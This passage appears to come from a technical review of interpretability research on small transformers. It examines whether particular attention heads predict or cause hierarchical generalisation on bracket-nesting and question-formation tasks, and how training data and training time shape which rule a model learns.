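Some models can evidently follow the nesting rule without such a head. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023) proves for a related bracket task that a transformer can succeed without the attention pattern the textbook algorithm would suggest. In the present task, for example, a feed-forward layer could mark each position where the depth is negative, and a later head could detect any marks by attending evenly to all positions. Biderman and colleagues cite Li and colleagues' study as evidence that clusters of behaviour correspond to different internal mechanisms.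 The correspondence is loose, since a third of the models on one side lack the head.

In the question task, 59 of the 79 models had the head, and 76% of those mostly moved the main auxiliary. Based on the reported figures, about 8 of the other 20 models (40%) did so too. The head is therefore informative, but less so than its F1 score of 0.80 suggests. F1 combines the share of positive predictions that are right with the share of positive cases found. Predicting that every model will move the main auxiliary also scores 0.80, because about two-thirds of them do.

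A better measure is AUROC, the probability that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen nesting model above a randomly chosen model of another kind. Random guessing scores 0.5. Li and colleagues compared three predictors on held-out bracket models, first holding out models at random and then holding out all 30 models with the same depth and weight decay.

| Predictor | Random models held out | A whole setting held out |
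|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Five general attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Hyperparameters | 0.95 | 0.54 |

When the held-out models are a random sample, the training settings predict the rule better than the attention heads do. Li and colleagues stress that predictions from the settings drop to chance when a whole combination of settings is new, but this was almost inevitable because the 30 models being ranked share the same depth and weight decay. They differ only in the number of heads per layer, which had no significant effect on the rule. The 0.73 result is more useful because it shows that the heads help to tell apart models whose main settings are identical.

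The general statistics, such as the largest attention weight and the share of attention on the last tenth of the string, predicted generalisation as well as the hierarchical heads did, though none of them measures nesting. Attention on familiar data therefore contains information about the rule, but knowing what the head computes did not make the prediction more accurate. It may still make prediction more practical, because using the statistics required 150 models whose behaviour was already known, while someone with a single model could look for a hierarchical head without such models.

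### A first-symbol rule left over from early training

Of the 30 one-layer models trained without weight decay, 18 followed neither of the two rules on the test strings. They answered "true" if the string began with an opening bracket and "false" if it began with a closing one. On training-like data, that rule would classify every true string correctly but only half of the false ones, for an accuracy of about 75%. The 18 models scored at least 99% on such data, so they could not have relied on the first symbol alone.

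Other one-layer models seem to have followed the first-symbol rule before learning the equal-count rule. About 55% of the test strings begin with a closing bracket, so the first-symbol rule scores about 55% when graded by the nesting rule. When Li and colleagues examined saved checkpoints with roughly that accuracy, the models' answers almost always matched the first-symbol rule.

They attribute this to a vestigial circuit, a set of components that the model needed early in training and no longer needs. They suggest that the model learned to suppress this circuit on familiar strings but not on unfamiliar ones. Weight decay would shrink such a circuit, and every one-layer model trained with weight decay ended up following the equal-count rule.

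The results also fit a simpler account with no suppression. A model might answer "true" only if the counts are equal and the first symbol is an opening bracket. The second condition makes no difference on training-like data, where every string with equal counts begins with an opening bracket. On the test strings the counts are always equal, so the answer depends only on the first symbol. The first-symbol check would still be a leftover in one sense, since the model could lose it without getting worse on training-like data. Li and colleagues inferred the circuit from the models' answers and did not locate it, and both accounts predict the same answers on all the strings they used.

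An early solution that has no visible effect on familiar data can still determine what a model does with unfamiliar data. The early solution here, checking whether a string begins with a closing bracket, doesn't fit the idea of a harmful shortcut well. Such a string is never properly nested, so the check catches some of the strings that the equal-count rule gets wrong. Li and colleagues write that leftover early solutions lower performance on unfamiliar data, but by their own measure, the models that kept the check scored about 55% and the models that lost it scored 0%.

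### Removing the heads that predict the rule

To test whether the hierarchical heads cause the behaviour they predict, Li and colleagues forced every head in bracket models to attend evenly to all earlier tokens. Models with violation-detecting heads got worse on the test strings, as expected if those heads help apply the nesting rule. Models with sign-matching heads got better, even though the presence of those heads also predicts that a model will follow the nesting rule. The results were the same when they replaced the attention patterns with their averages, and the effects were similar but smaller when they changed one head at a time.

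The test strings suggest a reason. They all end at depth 0, so a sign-matching head favours the positions that are not violations. In `())(` it attends most to positions 1, 2 and 4 and least to position 3, the only one that shows the string is badly nested. Uniform attention gives position 3 the same weight as the others. Li and colleagues did not test this explanation. They conjecture that sign-matching heads are side effects of learning the nesting rule or that they malfunction on unfamiliar strings. They doubt that the heads are leftovers, because weight decay makes them more common.

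This result applies more narrowly than the paper's abstract implies. It concerns heads classified by their attention on the test strings, whereas the predictions above used heads classified on training-like strings. A quarter of the heads that match signs on training-like strings switch to favouring violations on the test strings. When Li and colleagues grouped the models by their heads' behaviour on training-like strings, ablation tended to lower test accuracy for both types. The ablations therefore give no clear sign that the heads a researcher could find before seeing unfamiliar data work against the rule they predict.

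Spreading attention evenly lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, and the effects on familiar and unfamiliar strings were weakly correlated (0.24). Testing a head only on familiar data can miss most of what depends on it, as with BERT's L4.H0.

In the question models, ablation barely changed accuracy. Li and colleagues removed all the main-auxiliary heads together in each of the 59 models that had any. Accuracy on the test questions rose by 0.2 points with mean ablation and fell by 0.7 points with even attention, and neither change was statistically significant. Accuracy on familiar questions stayed perfect. Because the heads were removed together, they cannot have compensated for one another, but heads in later layers or just below the threshold could carry the same information. The pattern may also be a by-product of something else the model has learned.

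A head can therefore be a useful sign of a rule without being part of how the model applies it. Causal evidence can still be useful for prediction. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, used it to predict whether a language model's individual answers would be correct. In one task, the model has to say whether a price lies between two bounds, and the unfamiliar version replaces the dollar sign with a lira sign. The researchers located the activations that carry the result of this comparison on ordinary prompts, then copied those activations from the unfamiliar prompt into runs on ordinary ones. If the model gave the same answer as it had to the unfamiliar prompt, it was probably still using its usual method on that prompt, so they predicted that its answer there was right.

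Across five tasks, this method raised average AUROC by 13.84% over earlier methods, including ones that used activations with no known causal role. The two studies are compatible because Huang and colleagues predicted single answers from one model, while Li and colleagues predicted which rule each of many models would follow.

### When the deeper rule appears

The ablations and predictions describe finished models. The best evidence for the order of events in training comes from the question task. In *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*, Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023) trained models of five depths for 300,000 updates, with ten random seeds each. The training loss went flat at around 10,000 updates, and accuracy on familiar questions also levelled off early. Accuracy on the test questions kept rising long afterwards. At the best depth, its average rose from under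 40% when accuracy on familiar questions had levelled off to just under 90% at the end. Murty and colleagues call this late rise structural grokking. Unlike in ordinary grokking, the model already does well on new examples of the familiar kind before the rise begins.

*Transformers Generalize Linearly* (2021) reported that transformers strongly prefer rules based on word order. Murty and colleagues attribute this result to early stopping and unsuitable depths, but the training objective probably mattered too. *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* (Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024) compared objectives and found that models learned to move the main auxiliary much more often when they had to predict every word, including the words of the original statement. With this objective, accuracy on the test questions averaged about 75% over five seeds. Long training alone is not enough, because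 models that had to predict only the question still did much worse after 300,000 updates.

Murty and colleagues also checked whether simple internal measurements could predict which depths generalise. Attention became more concentrated during training at every depth, including those where models never learned the main-auxiliary rule. A better predictor was how closely a model's computation resembled building a sentence up from its phrases. This is a property of the whole network, so it does not identify any particular head.

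Ahuja and colleagues came closer to finding when heads emerge. They pruned the heads of a six-layer model at checkpoints 1,000 updates apart, much as Bhaskar and colleagues pruned BERT, but with different targets. One search used 100 test questions to look for heads that together move the main auxiliary. Another looked for heads that get familiar questions right and test questions wrong, which amounts to moving the first auxiliary.

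| Updates | Result |
|---|---|
| About 6,000 | The search first finds a set of heads that moves the first auxiliary |
| About 9,000 | The search first finds a set that moves the main auxiliary, while the full model scores 5% on the test questions |
| 15,000 | The full model scores 30%, while the two sets score 0% and 100% |
| Up to 300,000 | The full model moves towards the main-auxiliary rule, and both sets can mostly still be found |

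The model therefore already had heads sufficient for the deeper rule when, as a whole, it still almost always followed the shallow one. Because the search is given the right answers, it could in principle assemble a rule that the full model never computes. But it failed on untrained networks and did not fully succeed before about 9,000 updates, so training must have produced at least part of what it found.

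The gap of 3,000 updates is short compared with the time the full model takes to change its behaviour. Most of the delay seems to come after the necessary heads exist, while the model still gives more weight to the other rule. This resembles the competing-subnetworks explanation that did not fit fine-tuned BERT, except that here the losing subnetwork remains in the model.

A model can learn the main-auxiliary rule without first learning the first-auxiliary rule. Ahuja and colleagues added 10,000 training examples that only the main-auxiliary rule fits, and the model then generalised perfectly within a few thousand updates. They tried 128 search settings and could not find a set of heads that moved the first auxiliary. Individual heads might still perform a step that both rules require, such as finding the auxiliaries in a sentence, but this search would not reveal them.

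The two rules also cannot always be separated by head. In models with one head per layer, the searches generally found neither set, although these models scored about 70% on the test questions, which was higher than models with four heads per layer scored.

### Which training data settle the rule

Seeds still make a large difference, and the training data determine how large. Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, trained question models with 50 seeds per dataset and varied only the statements that the models had to copy. They distinguish centre-embedded statements, in which a clause separates the subject from its verb ("My unicorn who doesn't sing does move"), from statements in which the clause comes at the end. Predicting the verb in a centre-embedded statement requires keeping track of the subject across the clause, whereas in the other kind the subject is right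 beside its verb.

| Centre-embedded share of the copied statements | Behaviour on the test questions |
|---|---|
| 100% | Most models move the main auxiliary |
| 99% | Far fewer models do so reliably |
| 1% | Models consistently move the first auxiliary |
| 0% | About 25% accuracy, as expected from guessing among four auxiliaries |

The copied statements never show how to form a question, but they largely determine which rule the model applies to questions. The last two rows also show that models trained without any centre-embedded sentences followed neither rule on the test questions, so the shallow rule is not simply what a model uses when it has learned nothing better.

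To measure how much a run fluctuates, Qin and colleagues saved a checkpoint every 2,000 updates and averaged the changes in test accuracy from one to the next:

$$\text{TV} = \frac{1}{|T|} \sum_{t \in T} \lvert \text{Acc}_t - \text{Acc}_{t-1} \rvert$$

Runs with little fluctuation ended at either 0% or 100% accuracy on the test questions. Other runs swung widely between the two, sometimes until the end of training, while accuracy on familiar questions stayed constant. Mixing the two kinds of copied statement made these unstable runs more common.

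The variety of sentence structures also mattered. With fewer than five structures among the centre-embedded statements, models handled those structures correctly but could not extend the rule to others. With 5 to 20 structures, training became unstable. With at least 50, the models reliably settled on the main-auxiliary rule. A similar pattern appeared when the data favoured the first-auxiliary rule, so variety helps a model settle on a general rule, whether or not that rule is correct.

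On the original data, which mix both kinds of statement, every run scored 0% on the test questions when the training loss levelled off, and the runs diverged only afterwards. Qin and colleagues attribute this late change to competition between the two kinds of statement. Without it, they report, a model learns one rule or the other straight away. The shallow rule therefore comes first partly because of the data, in addition to the reasons simple features are faster to learn in the solvable models.

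### What has a date and what does not

The rules appear in the same order in the bracket models. Models that ended up comparing counts often settled on that rule at about the time they mastered the training task, while models that ended up with the nesting rule often took much longer. Test accuracy at the very start of training is misleading, though. Models then tend to label all the test strings false, probably because the false strings in training are more varied. The nesting rule gives the same labels, so these models can seem to have learned it already.

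There are no such dates for the hierarchical heads, which Li and colleagues found in finished models. Their results show that heads present at the end of training help predict the rule a model follows then, but not that the heads formed before the model adopted the rule, or that a head found early would have predicted it.

The unstable question runs make such a forecast even harder. Li and colleagues trained their question models using Qin and colleagues' procedure and labelled each one by its behaviour at 300,000 updates. A run that was still switching between rules at that point might have received the opposite label a few thousand updates earlier.

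To test whether attention heads give early warning of how a model will generalise, one could score the heads at a checkpoint where the models still behave alike on unfamiliar data, then check whether the scores predict which rule each model eventually follows. Li and colleagues saved five checkpoints of their bracket models, which is enough for a rough version of this test.
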